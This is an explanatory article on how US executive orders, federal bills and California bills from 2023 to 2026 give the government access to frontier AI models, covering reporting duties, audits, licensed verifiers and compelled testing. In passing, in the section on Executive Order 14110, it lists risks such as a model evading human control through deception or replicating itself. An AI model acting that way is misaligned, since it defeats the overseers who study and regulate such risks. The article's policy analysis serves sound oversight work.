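# Government access to frontier AI models in US bills, laws and executive orders, 2023 to 2026

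## What it means for a government to have access to an AI model

Government access to an AI model is the ability of public officials to learn what the model can do, through its maker's reports, an outside assessor or their own tests. In the United States, the main texts start in October 2023, when President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) told the Commerce Department to make companies report the results of certain safety tests. Two presidents, members of Congress and several state legislatures have since written rules or proposals, which differ widely in how much access they give. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, mostly requires companies to publish documents. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that has not become law, would make them hand over the model itself on request. Most of the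 others are closer to SB 53, and very few would let officials test a model against its maker's will.

### The models, the threshold and the tests

A general-purpose AI model learns from a very large body of text, code or images, and can then write, program and carry out tasks that nobody specifically built it for. A frontier model is one of the most capable of these models, and its developer is the company that trains it. Training produces the model weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's permission and can also alter it, for instance by training it to stop refusing dangerous requests. For this reason, access to the weights is the most a government could ask for, and developers guard the weights more closely than anything else.

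Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a model do something harmful or forbidden, such as helping with a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Biden's order, the first major federal text on the subject, defined it as a structured search for flaws, often conducted "in collaboration with developers of AI", which suggests that companies would take part willingly.

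Lawmakers also need a way to distinguish frontier models from other models, and most use the amount of computation that went into training. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single calculation such as multiplying two numbers. A computing cluster that performs 10^20 operations a second would take about eleven and a half days to reach it at full theoretical speed, and longer in practice. SB 53 counts later rounds of training as well as the original run, so a developer can cross the threshold by training an older model further.

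This threshold is attractive because a developer can calculate the number before any testing, but it is a crude measure of danger. Training methods improve, so a given ability takes fewer operations over time, and a model below the threshold may come to do what only models above it once could. The California Legislature conceded in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), another bill, would let a Commerce Department official raise but not lower the figure as algorithms and hardware become more efficient. Raising it would release harmless models from the rules, but the rules still wouldn't cover dangerous models below the threshold.

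The alternative is to define the category by what a model can do. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, classified tests of cyber capability determine which models count, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The drawback is that someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the order covers it.

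Testing a model before release has two advantages for a government over buying a subscription afterwards. The first is that the test can be more accurate. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the safeguards on a released model can hide how capable it is, and that usage limits can keep the number of trials too low for a reliable result. Before release, a developer can give testers a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse requests, so that refusals do not obscure what the model can do. The second advantage is that an early finding can still change the decision to release. This is especially important if the developer plans to publish the weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

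Early access is often short. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside testers, Apollo Research and the UK government's AI institute, had access to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week.

### Six levels of access

Researchers usually classify access by how much of the system a tester can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes four kinds. Black-box access lets a tester send inputs and read outputs. Gray-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it uses to choose words. White-box access lets the tester inspect the whole model, including its weights, and retrain it. "Outside-the-box" access provides information about how the developer built and deployed the system.

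That scheme works well for evaluators, but a law must also settle who examines the model and who receives the results. It therefore helps to sort the US bills, laws and executive orders roughly by how much officials must rely on the developer's word. There are six levels, from most reliance to least.

1. Published documents. Under SB 53 a large developer must post its safety framework, meaning its written rules for finding and reducing severe risks. With each new frontier model it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments. State officials learn what any reader learns, minus whatever the developer redacts to protect trade secrets or security.

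2. Reports to the government of the developer's own test results. The red-team reports under Executive Order 14110 were of this kind. Officials may see more than the public does, but the company still ran the tests and wrote them up.

3. An audit by a firm the developer hires. The FRONTIER Act would have large developers pay an outside auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own frameworks. The fee could not depend on the findings. The developer could, however, make the auditor read files on its premises and restrict note-taking.

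4. An assessment by a verifier whom the government licenses. For the very largest developers the same bill adds an independent verification organization, or IVO, a private assessor with a federal license. The IVO would see unredacted records and systems and could question staff. Its job would be to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, where the auditor only checks whether the company kept to them. Its report would reach the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time.

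5. Tests that the government runs itself, through controlled access. Government staff put their own tasks to the model while the developer keeps the weights. In 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to testing of this sort before release, as CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported.

6. Transfer of the weights, code and training data. Under the Senate bill, the Secretary of Energy could request all of these, along with details of the model's architecture and training.

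The order is not strict. A government tester who can only type questions and read answers may learn less about how a company manages its risks than a licensed verifier with free access to the company's files. Controlled access can also come close to outright transfer. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* describes "de facto white-box" access, in which testers can run any analysis they like on a model but cannot copy its parameters. A government with this access could study the model nearly as deeply as it could after a transfer, without taking custody of it.

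A government that holds a model's weights or sensitive details about it also has to protect them. The Congressional Research Service warns that pooling sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target, and the weights would presumably be a more attractive target than the details.

### What counts as compelled testing

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside access to frontier systems still depends on the developer's discretion and is often limited to black-box access. Compelled testing would remove that discretion by legally requiring the developer to let the government, or a tester the government chooses, run its own tests on a model, with someone other than the developer deciding what to test.

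Requiring a company to test its own model differs from government access because the company remains the tester. Even if it tests honestly, it may miss what a specialist in nerve agents or network intrusion would have found. Requiring it to hire an auditor brings in an outsider, but the company picks the auditor, who usually checks whether the company followed its own rules, so a company with weak rules can still pass.

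Licensed verifiers are hard to classify. The government decides who is eligible, the developer chooses one of them, and the verifier may examine systems as well as paperwork. Under the definition used here, this arrangement falls just short of compelled testing. If the government licensed only one verifier, the developer would have no choice, and most of the difference would disappear.

The power to stop a release is also separate from access. For example, on June 12, 2026, the federal government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply, and that the government's letter gave no specifics about the security concern. The Commerce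 Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

Officials had thus taken two leading models off the market, but Anthropic did not mention a duty to submit to tests in its account of the order. A company in that position has a strong reason to answer a reviewer's questions, so the power to stop a model can indirectly give the government access. But that cooperation does not give the government a standing right to examine the next model.

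### Who can require what

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. To bind a private company, the president needs a statute that Congress has already passed. Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about industry and national defense. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis for the June directive to Anthropic. The Commerce Department has regularly sent private letters under that law imposing license requirements on exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, but Just Security calls the breadth of the Anthropic directive unprecedented.

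A president who has no such statute, or prefers not to use one, can only ask developers for access. Executive Order 14409 asks for early access, and under its text in the Federal Register, that section cannot be read to authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A later president can also easily rescind an order, as President Trump did with Biden's on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office.

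Within constitutional limits, Congress can create new duties and attach penalties to them by passing a bill through both chambers and either getting the president's signature or overriding a veto. Until then, the bill binds nobody. On September 29, 2025, California's governor signed SB 53, which now has the force of law. The same day, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which went to committee. The FRONTIER Act also went to committee, on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

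States can also pass laws, and a governor can also veto a bill. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and more demanding proposal than SB 53. He then convened a working group on how to regulate frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), and SB 53 followed.

Federal law can displace state law, which lawyers call preemption. The FRONTIER Act would preempt state laws that impose new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50. A bill can therefore give the federal government more access to models while reducing a state's access. The Justice Department has also challenged a state law in court, joining a suit by the developer xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

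### The federal testing office

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does much of this testing. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, when the department renamed it and adjusted its priorities, according to the research-policy group SSTI.

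The office's name has since changed again. Under Executive Order 14434 of September 29, 2026, agencies are switching to the term "super intelligence", and NASA is revising its communications accordingly, according to a note on Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024), a NASA web page. The office's page is now headed NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, though the older name, CAISI, is still more familiar.

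CAISI is a testing office and a point of contact for industry, not a regulator. NIST lists CAISI's tasks as making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and helping industry write voluntary standards. The list includes no power to demand a model, fine a company or block a release. A developer can legally decline to sign an agreement with CAISI, and one that signs has some say over the terms.

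### Five questions for any instrument

The arrangements above are easier to tell apart by asking five plain questions than by using labels such as "oversight" and "independent evaluation", which cover all of them.

Government access to an AI model varies by what the developer hands over, who runs the tests, who chose the tester, and when access is given. The developer may hand over a summary, its full records, a way to query the model, or the weights. A report due on the day of release can inform the public, but it leaves officials no time to act before the release.

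The penalties for a developer that refuses access vary. The FRONTIER Act would cap most of its fines at $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a new violation. The Senate bill would set a minimum fine of $1 million a day and bar the developer from deploying the model. Executive Order 14409 sets no penalty because it imposes no duty.

The measures also differ in who may see the results. Under SB 53, the confidential summaries that California receives are exempt from public-records requests. The FRONTIER Act would do the same for IVO reports held by the federal government, but developers would have to publish redacted copies. Much of the testing under the Senate bill would be classified. The developer would receive a formal report and Congress would receive a plan that draws on the findings, but the bill does not require the Department of Energy to publish either.

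## Executive Order 14110: reporting red-team results to the federal government

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Much of it directed federal agencies, but section 4.2 affected private companies. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring them to report on their most powerful models, including the results of red-team tests.

Section 4.2 required a company to report the tests it had run, but it didn't require the company to run any or let officials run their own. Commentators nevertheless often describe it as a testing mandate. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, refers to the section's "AI model testing and reporting requirements", and Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, write that Biden used an old defense statute to require model testing.

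### Which companies had to report

The duty covered companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", the order's name for roughly what later texts call a frontier model. The order defined this as a model that learns from broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (essentially its weights), and works across many kinds of task. Such a model usually learns by self-supervision, which means predicting hidden pieces of the data, such as the next word of a text, instead of learning from examples that people have labeled. It also performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order lists three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically,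 and evading human control through deception.

A developer couldn't escape the definition by adding safeguards, which makes sense, since anyone who stole the weights could remove them.

The order set an interim threshold based on training compute, so that nobody had to test a model to find out whether the duty covered it. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genetic code, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Section 4.2 gives no reason for the difference, but presumably it is that specialized biology models are much smaller than general-purpose ones and might still help someone design a pathogen. Some of these models would have had too few parameters or too narrow a use to meet the order's own definition, but the interim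 threshold covered "any model" above it.

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that ran the reporting, wrote in the Federal Register (2024) that the general threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". So the reporting duty mostly applied to models that companies were still training or planning.

Section 4.2 also covered computing hardware. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. The interim threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second, in a single data center with very fast connections between the machines. From these reports, officials would learn who had the means to train a frontier model, even if the owner hadn't announced one. A separate part of the section, which relied on a different statute, the International Emergency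 Economic Powers Act, directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

### What they had to hand over

Companies had to report three kinds of information "on an ongoing basis". The first was their current and planned training activities and the physical and digital security around the training. The second was who owned and possessed the model weights and how the companies protected them, though they did not have to hand over the weights themselves. The third was their red-team results and what they had done in response.

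The red-team clause had two versions, one for before federal testing guidance existed and one for after. Section 4.1 of the order gave NIST 270 days, until late July 2024, to produce guidelines that would enable developers to red-team their models. Until then, a company had to report "the results of any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four subjects:

- whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
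- whether it could discover software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them
- whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- whether it could replicate or spread itself

Once the guidance existed, the company had to report how its model performed in "relevant AI red-team testing based on guidance developed by NIST".

Under the interim version, the company decided what to test. If it had run no tests on biological weapons, it had no results on them to report. A company that tested more therefore had more to disclose, which was an incentive to test less, though a blank answer about biological weapons would presumably have prompted questions.

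The later version is harder to interpret. It contains no instruction to test, and the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) describes the frameworks that NIST and the AI Safety Institute published for managing these risks as voluntary. One could still argue that it presupposed testing under the guidance by every company, since otherwise the clause would have little to apply to. Taken literally, though, the change could have reduced what companies had to report, because a company that tested by its own methods could argue that its results were not "based on guidance" from NIST.

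Neither version gave officials access to a model. Elsewhere in the order, Biden had the government prepare to do some testing. The Energy Department was to build tools for evaluating whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats, but it only had to consult AI companies "as appropriate". The Department of Homeland Security could only recommend how to regulate models that posed such risks, including possible "requirements for safety evaluations".

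Section 4.2 also set no reporting deadline tied to a model's release and no safety standard that a model had to meet. A company with alarming results had to report them, but the section did not stop it from releasing the model. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, nevertheless said in an interview published by Carrier Management (2024) that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public", and that companies had to "meet that bar".

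### How a defense statute reached AI labs

Section 4.2 relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War so the government could make private industry supply what the military needed. That purpose is only indirectly connected to reporting red-team results.

1. The Act lets the president collect information. Section 705, as it stands in the U.S. Code, entitles the president to obtain information and require reports from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", where this is necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. Since 2003 the text has expressly included information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

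2. BIS holds this power on the president's behalf. An earlier order, Executive Order 13603, delegated it to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to BIS.

3. The defense industry uses AI. BIS pointed out that manufacturers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already build AI models into their equipment, as do makers of signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software. More capable models could improve all of these, so the government needs to know who is developing them.

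4. The defense industry needs AI that is reliable and secure. A model that behaves unpredictably could cause fatal accidents in military equipment, and an enemy might disable or manipulate it. BIS therefore wanted to know how companies had tested and protected their models.

5. Adversaries may use the models too. BIS argued that the government needs red-team results on bioweapons and hacking so that it can decide whether to invest in countermeasures, or in safeguards against theft and misuse.

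The fifth step is the weakest part of the legal argument because it has the least connection to the Act's purposes. Counting the companies that build an important technology is an ordinary industrial survey, but to cover a company's bioweapons tests, BIS had to treat a model's dangerous capabilities as a question of defense supply.

Section 705 also punishes willful failure to report with a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, and a court can punish continued defiance of a subpoena as contempt. The fine would be trivial for any company that can afford 10^26 operations, but the threat of prison might deter its executives. If a company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not publish what it submits unless the president determines that secrecy would harm the national defense.

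Section 705 of the Defense Production Act also allows the president to inspect a person's "premises or property", a power that section 4.2 of Biden's order did not try to use. A bold government lawyer might argue that a model is property. Ball and Frazier doubt that this argument would succeed, since they see the information power as a way to find weak points in supply chains. They conclude that compelled disclosure of a model "does not fit neatly" into the Act.

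### Did the order stretch the Act?

Mehra's policy brief, published by the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, argues that even the reporting duty exceeded the president's authority. Section 705 gives the president discretion only in enforcing or administering the Act, which is meant to ensure that critical goods and services are available for national defense. Past presidents used the Act to expand mining in the 1950s, speed up construction of the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, and get ventilators built during the COVID-19 pandemic. Mehra argues that AI was not in short supply, citing market revenues of more than $214 billion in the year after the order. In Mehra's view, the reports would have been more useful for designing future regulation than for supplying the military.

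Mehra adds that a court might apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to conclude that Congress granted a power of great economic or political significance unless it said so clearly.

To show that the order lacked a connection to defense, Mehra quotes aims such as labeling AI-generated content and preventing bias, but these come from the order's opening statements of purpose and policy. Section 4.2 has a narrower purpose, the availability of reliable AI "including for the national defense", and the red-team results it covered concerned subjects such as weapons and hacking. The claim of great economic significance also looks doubtful. Mehra gives no cost figures, and BIS had estimated in September 2024 that regular reporting would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, or about 330 hours each if there were fifteen of them. The point about supply is harder to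 answer, because searching for dangerous capabilities isn't much like searching for shortages.

Mehra does accept that a president could use the Act to make AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities, and expects courts would defer to such an order if it guarded against foreign adversaries. The order would need to have a concrete connection to defense capabilities, address a specific threat, and use measures that serve a tangible defense need. The disagreement is therefore more about which reports a president may compel from AI companies, and for what reason, than about whether a president may compel any.

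The main reply to critics of this use of the Defense Production Act is the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. The Commerce Department has mostly used section 705 of the Act for compulsory surveys of industry. It assessed the American AI sector as early as 1994 and completed an assessment of information and communications technology supply chains in February 2022. The Institute calls the critics' public objections "legally dubious", including the objection that the Act is about production and not restriction. The Institute seems clearly right about that objection, since a duty to report doesn't restrict what a company may build or sell.

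The earlier surveys are a limited precedent because, as the Institute concedes, each covered an industry at a single point in time, while section 4.2 required reports indefinitely and in peacetime. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush objected that collecting such data from companies in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans". His objection had no legal force and evidently didn't persuade Congress, which added industry studies to section 705 eleven years later.

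No court seems to have settled the matter. When the Institute published its analysis in 2024, nobody had sued to block the reporting duty. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden's AI Overreach* (2024) announced a related freedom-of-information lawsuit that January. The foundation wanted the government's records on why it had used the Act.

### The 2024 survey and what came back

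BIS issued its first survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline. The survey was mandatory for companies that BIS had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the companies would have 30 days to answer and that unwillingness to comply would be "a red flag" (Shepardson, 2024, for Reuters). On January 29, the White House announced that it had used the Act to "compel" developers to report, according to Norman-Diamond (2024).

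Raimondo sometimes made the survey sound broader than the order. According to *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests*, *Wired* quoted her as saying that companies would have to report "every time they train a new large language model". The order set its threshold at 10^26 operations, so it did not require this for most language models.

Very little is public about what the companies reported. In October 2024 the Commerce Department announced that companies had notified it of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models, and their large computing clusters. It didn't name the companies, count the reports or describe any findings, and the Defense Production Act's confidentiality rule allowed it to disclose little of this. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the reports changed any official's mind, or whether some companies had no bioweapons tests to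 report.

The same announcement says that the AI Safety Institute had signed agreements with two leading developers and had finished testing one new model before its release. The agreements provided hands-on access, which section 4.2 never did. Government testing therefore depended on the developer's consent, even while reporting was compulsory.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

The survey was a one-off, but the order required "ongoing" reports, so on September 11, 2024 BIS proposed a system for collecting them. Every quarter, a company would email BIS if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a large computing cluster, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. It would then have 14 days to fix any incomplete answer and seven days to respond to any request for clarification.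 For seven quarters after its last reportable activity, the company would still have to confirm each quarter that it had nothing new to report.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the rule's thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology firms. Biology models would get a separate survey.

The proposal differed from the order in two ways that affected government access. First, it dropped the reference to NIST's guidance, so a company would have to report its results in "relevant AI red-team testing" whether or not it had followed that guidance, which closed a gap in the order's wording. Second, BIS added a fourth topic, covering any other information about a model's safety and reliability or about risks to national security. BIS presented this topic as something the order mandated, although section 4.2 lists only three kinds of information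 about models. The topic was broad enough that officials could have asked why a company had skipped a particular test, but they couldn't have run the test themselves or required the company to run it.

Quarterly reporting would also have been better at revealing training plans than at catching a dangerous model before release. Suppose a company sent its notice on July 15, finished training in August, and released the model in September. BIS would have known about the training run since July, but unless it happened to ask for the red-team results before the release, it might not have received them until after the next notice on October 15, when the model was already in use.

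The public could comment until October 11, 2024. Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) asked BIS to withdraw the rule, calling it an abuse of a Korean War-era law that would burden developers and threaten their proprietary information. The research group IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommended a voluntary channel for individual employees and third parties to report to BIS. This would have addressed a basic weakness of the scheme, that officials would learn about a company's tests only from the company.

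### Revocation

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, a little over three months after the comment period closed. BIS appears never to have finalized the proposed rule, and seems to have dropped it without a formal withdrawal once the order was rescinded. The entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), still listed the rule as unfinished, based on a copy from November 2024. *Docket No. 240905-0231* in FR Tracker, an index of federal regulatory documents, shows the September proposal as the only document in its docket, with no final rule or notice of withdrawal.

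The revocation did not change section 705, which lasts as long as the Act is in effect and for two years afterwards. During that time, a president who accepts the Biden administration's reading of the Act could send AI companies another compulsory survey without new legislation. In 2026, President Trump chose voluntary access instead, with Executive Order 14409.

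## California's SB 1047: third-party audits and the Attorney General's right to see them

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. The bill would have required developers to test their models and hire an outside auditor every year, and it would have let the state's Attorney General read the auditor's full report. Biden's order, by contrast, only asked companies for the results of tests they had chosen to run. The Assembly passed the final version on August 28, and the Senate passed it on August 29 by 29 votes to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, published by Wiener's office. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill a month later, so it never took effect.

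### Which models the bill covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered a newly trained model if training took more than 10^26 operations, as in Biden's order, and the computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The bill also covered some fine-tuned models, meaning finished models trained further on new data. If a company spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model, the result counted as a new covered model and that company became its developer.

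The cost condition could have narrowed the bill's coverage over time. If computing prices halved, a model that took 10^26 operations and cost $100 million would have cost $50 million, and only models above 2 × 10^26 operations would have met both conditions. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could have changed the number of operations, but only the Legislature could have changed the dollar figure, apart from adjustments for inflation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) acknowledged that lawmakers might have to revisit the figure if cheaper models turned out to be dangerous. The committee also estimated that the most advanced models of the day had used about a tenth of 10^26 operations, so the bill, like Biden's order, mostly concerned models that did not exist yet.

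The bill dealt only with "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms to public safety of similar severity also counted. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

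### What developers had to write, test and record

Before training a covered model, a developer had to write a safety framework, which the bill called a "safety and security protocol". The framework had to describe the developer's protections, its testing procedure and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. It also had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it, which an audit requires. The developer then had to follow the framework as written and put senior staff in charge of compliance.

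The next duties applied before the developer used the model for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance. They covered internal use too, so a developer could not have used an unreleased model to work on its own products without first assessing whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer had to record the specific tests and results in enough detail "for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and keep the record for as long as the model was publicly available plus five years.

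This closed the main gap in Biden's order, which required no tests. But the bill didn't specify who the third parties were, and it gave them no right to the record or to the model. An outsider who obtained the record could have repeated the tests only on the version the developer sold to the public, with its safeguards in place.

Finally, a developer could not use or release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The developer made this judgment without needing the state's approval, but the Attorney General could challenge it in court.

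### The audit clause

From January 1, 2026, every developer of a covered model would have had to "retain" a third-party auditor each year. In practice, the developer would have chosen and paid the auditor. The state kept no list of approved firms, and the bill didn't stop a developer from dropping an auditor whose findings it disliked. Unlike the later FRONTIER Act, it also didn't stop a developer from tying the auditor's fee to the findings.

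SB 1047 would have required the Government Operations Agency to issue binding rules for auditors, including rules on their independence, by January 1, 2027, a year after the audit duty was to begin. Until then, auditors would only have had to follow "best practices for auditors", and there were few established practices for auditing a frontier developer. When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a similar duty for SB 53 in 2025, it chose a 2030 start date to give what it called a nascent industry time to grow.

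The bill required the developer to give the auditor unredacted materials "as necessary" for the audit. These would surely have included the full safety framework and the test records, and probably internal documents showing whether staff had followed the framework. The bill had no procedure for settling disputes over what was necessary.

The bill required the auditor to assess the developer's compliance with all of its safety duties under the bill, not just its own framework. Those duties included taking reasonable care to prevent critical harms and not releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, so a company could have faithfully followed a weak framework and still violated them. The auditor's report had to identify any violations, recommend improvements, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the staff responsible for compliance had real authority. The lead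 auditor had to sign the report, and an auditor who knowingly misrepresented something important could have been fined.

The developer then had to publish the report and send the same version to the Attorney General. It could redact whatever was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, Calvin argued that audits would help ensure that companies used redactions appropriately. That is plausible for the safety framework, which the auditor could read in full, but less convincing for the audit report, because the developer redacted it after the auditor had finished.

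No clause let the auditor or the state run tests on the model, so an auditor could have reported that a developer's bioweapons tests were poor but could not have insisted on running better ones. An auditor could have argued that the model was one of the necessary "materials" because the risk was impossible to judge without testing. But the bill referred to *unredacted* materials, which suggests documents, and a developer would have had a good case for refusing. The Agency might have tried to require independent tests through its audit rules, though developers would presumably have raised the same objection.

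The audit was also annual and not tied to a release. If an auditor finished its review in January, and the developer completed a new model in March and released it in April, the next audit might not have examined that model until the following January, nine months after its release.

### What the Attorney General could demand

The bill would have required developers to send the Attorney General some documents without being asked. They would have sent the redacted safety framework before training began and the redacted audit report every year. Within 30 days of first using or releasing a model, and annually after that, they would also have sent a statement of compliance signed by their chief technology officer or someone more senior. The statement had to give the outcome of the critical-harm assessment and describe the testing behind it. Developers would have had 72 hours to report safety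 incidents, such as the theft of model weights.

The bill would have let the Attorney General see the unredacted framework and the unredacted audit report on request, and it exempted both from California's public-records law. It did not give a similar right of access to the test records, the weights or the model. Without a lawsuit, the state would have known about the tests only from the developer's description and the auditor's opinion of them.

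Under the bill, a developer also could not have stopped staff, contractors or unpaid safety advisers from telling the Attorney General about a violation, or about an unreasonable risk of critical harm even where nobody had broken the law. Their reports could have been valuable, because an employee might know about a test the company had left out of its statement.

It's less clear what would have happened to a developer that refused a request. The largest fines were up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million if that computing power cost $100 million. But these fines applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, and withholding an audit report would rarely do so. The Attorney General could still have asked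 a court to order the developer to comply, but Calvin says injunctions are hard to get in California because the wrongful act must threaten irreparable injury. A refusal would also have drawn the attention of the state's top law enforcement official, which may have deterred developers more than the penalties.

### How the state's role shrank

The state would have learned much more under earlier versions of the bill than the Attorney General would have under the final text. As introduced, the bill would have created a Frontier Model Division within California's Department of Technology to oversee developers, according to DLA Piper's *California's SB-1047* (2024). The April 8 version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), required a developer that could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities before training to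 certify its reasons to the Division under penalty of perjury. Other developers had to test the model after training and, if it passed, send the Division the tests' "specific methodology and results".

In June the Assembly committee replaced this system of exemptions for safe models and made outside audits compulsory. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an auditor accredited by the Division before it could use or release a covered model. The developer would have chosen from the accredited auditors, much as with the licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act. The committee also placed the Division under a new five-member Board of Frontier Models, since the Division would now help decide who had to comply and how strictly.

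By July 3, the California Legislature had replaced the certificate and the accreditation of auditors with an annual audit starting in 2028, so an auditor could no longer hold up a release. The Division would still have received every full safety framework. It would also have received the latest audit report with each annual certification, which had to be made under penalty of perjury.

In August, Wiener removed the Division. Calvin attributes this to worries about "excessive institutional overhead". Developers would now send the Attorney General statements of compliance instead of certifications, without the new perjury liability. They would provide redacted documents and give access to the full versions on request, instead of delivering the full versions automatically. The Government Operations Agency took over the compute threshold, safety guidance and rules for auditors. The bill kept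 the Board and expanded it to nine members, including experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety. The Board would approve the Agency's rules and guidance but had no right to see developers' documents.

Removing the Division probably mattered more than removing the penalty of perjury. The Division would have had a standing duty to read what developers sent, publish summaries and advise the Attorney General on possible violations. Under the final text, the Attorney General's office would have had to decide for itself when to ask for an unredacted report, and would have needed staff who could understand it.

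Other changes strengthened the bill. The final version moved the start of the audits from 2028 up to 2026 and made the rules for auditors binding, where the July version had offered only optional guidance. It also gave the public the right to read redacted frameworks and audit reports, which earlier versions had sent only to the Division.

### The case for the bill and the objections to it

Supporters argued that companies would not voluntarily disclose enough about their models' dangers. The Assembly committee opened its analysis with a letter from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, who wrote that these companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The committee also argued that the cost would be modest, since the risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines and procedures that developers already claimed to follow.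 If so, the bill mainly added a way to check those claims, most directly through the audit.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). OpenAI and other critics preferred that Congress regulate AI safety. Wiener agreed that federal regulation would be better but called Congress paralyzed, according to LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill will likely head to Gov. Gavin Newsom's*.

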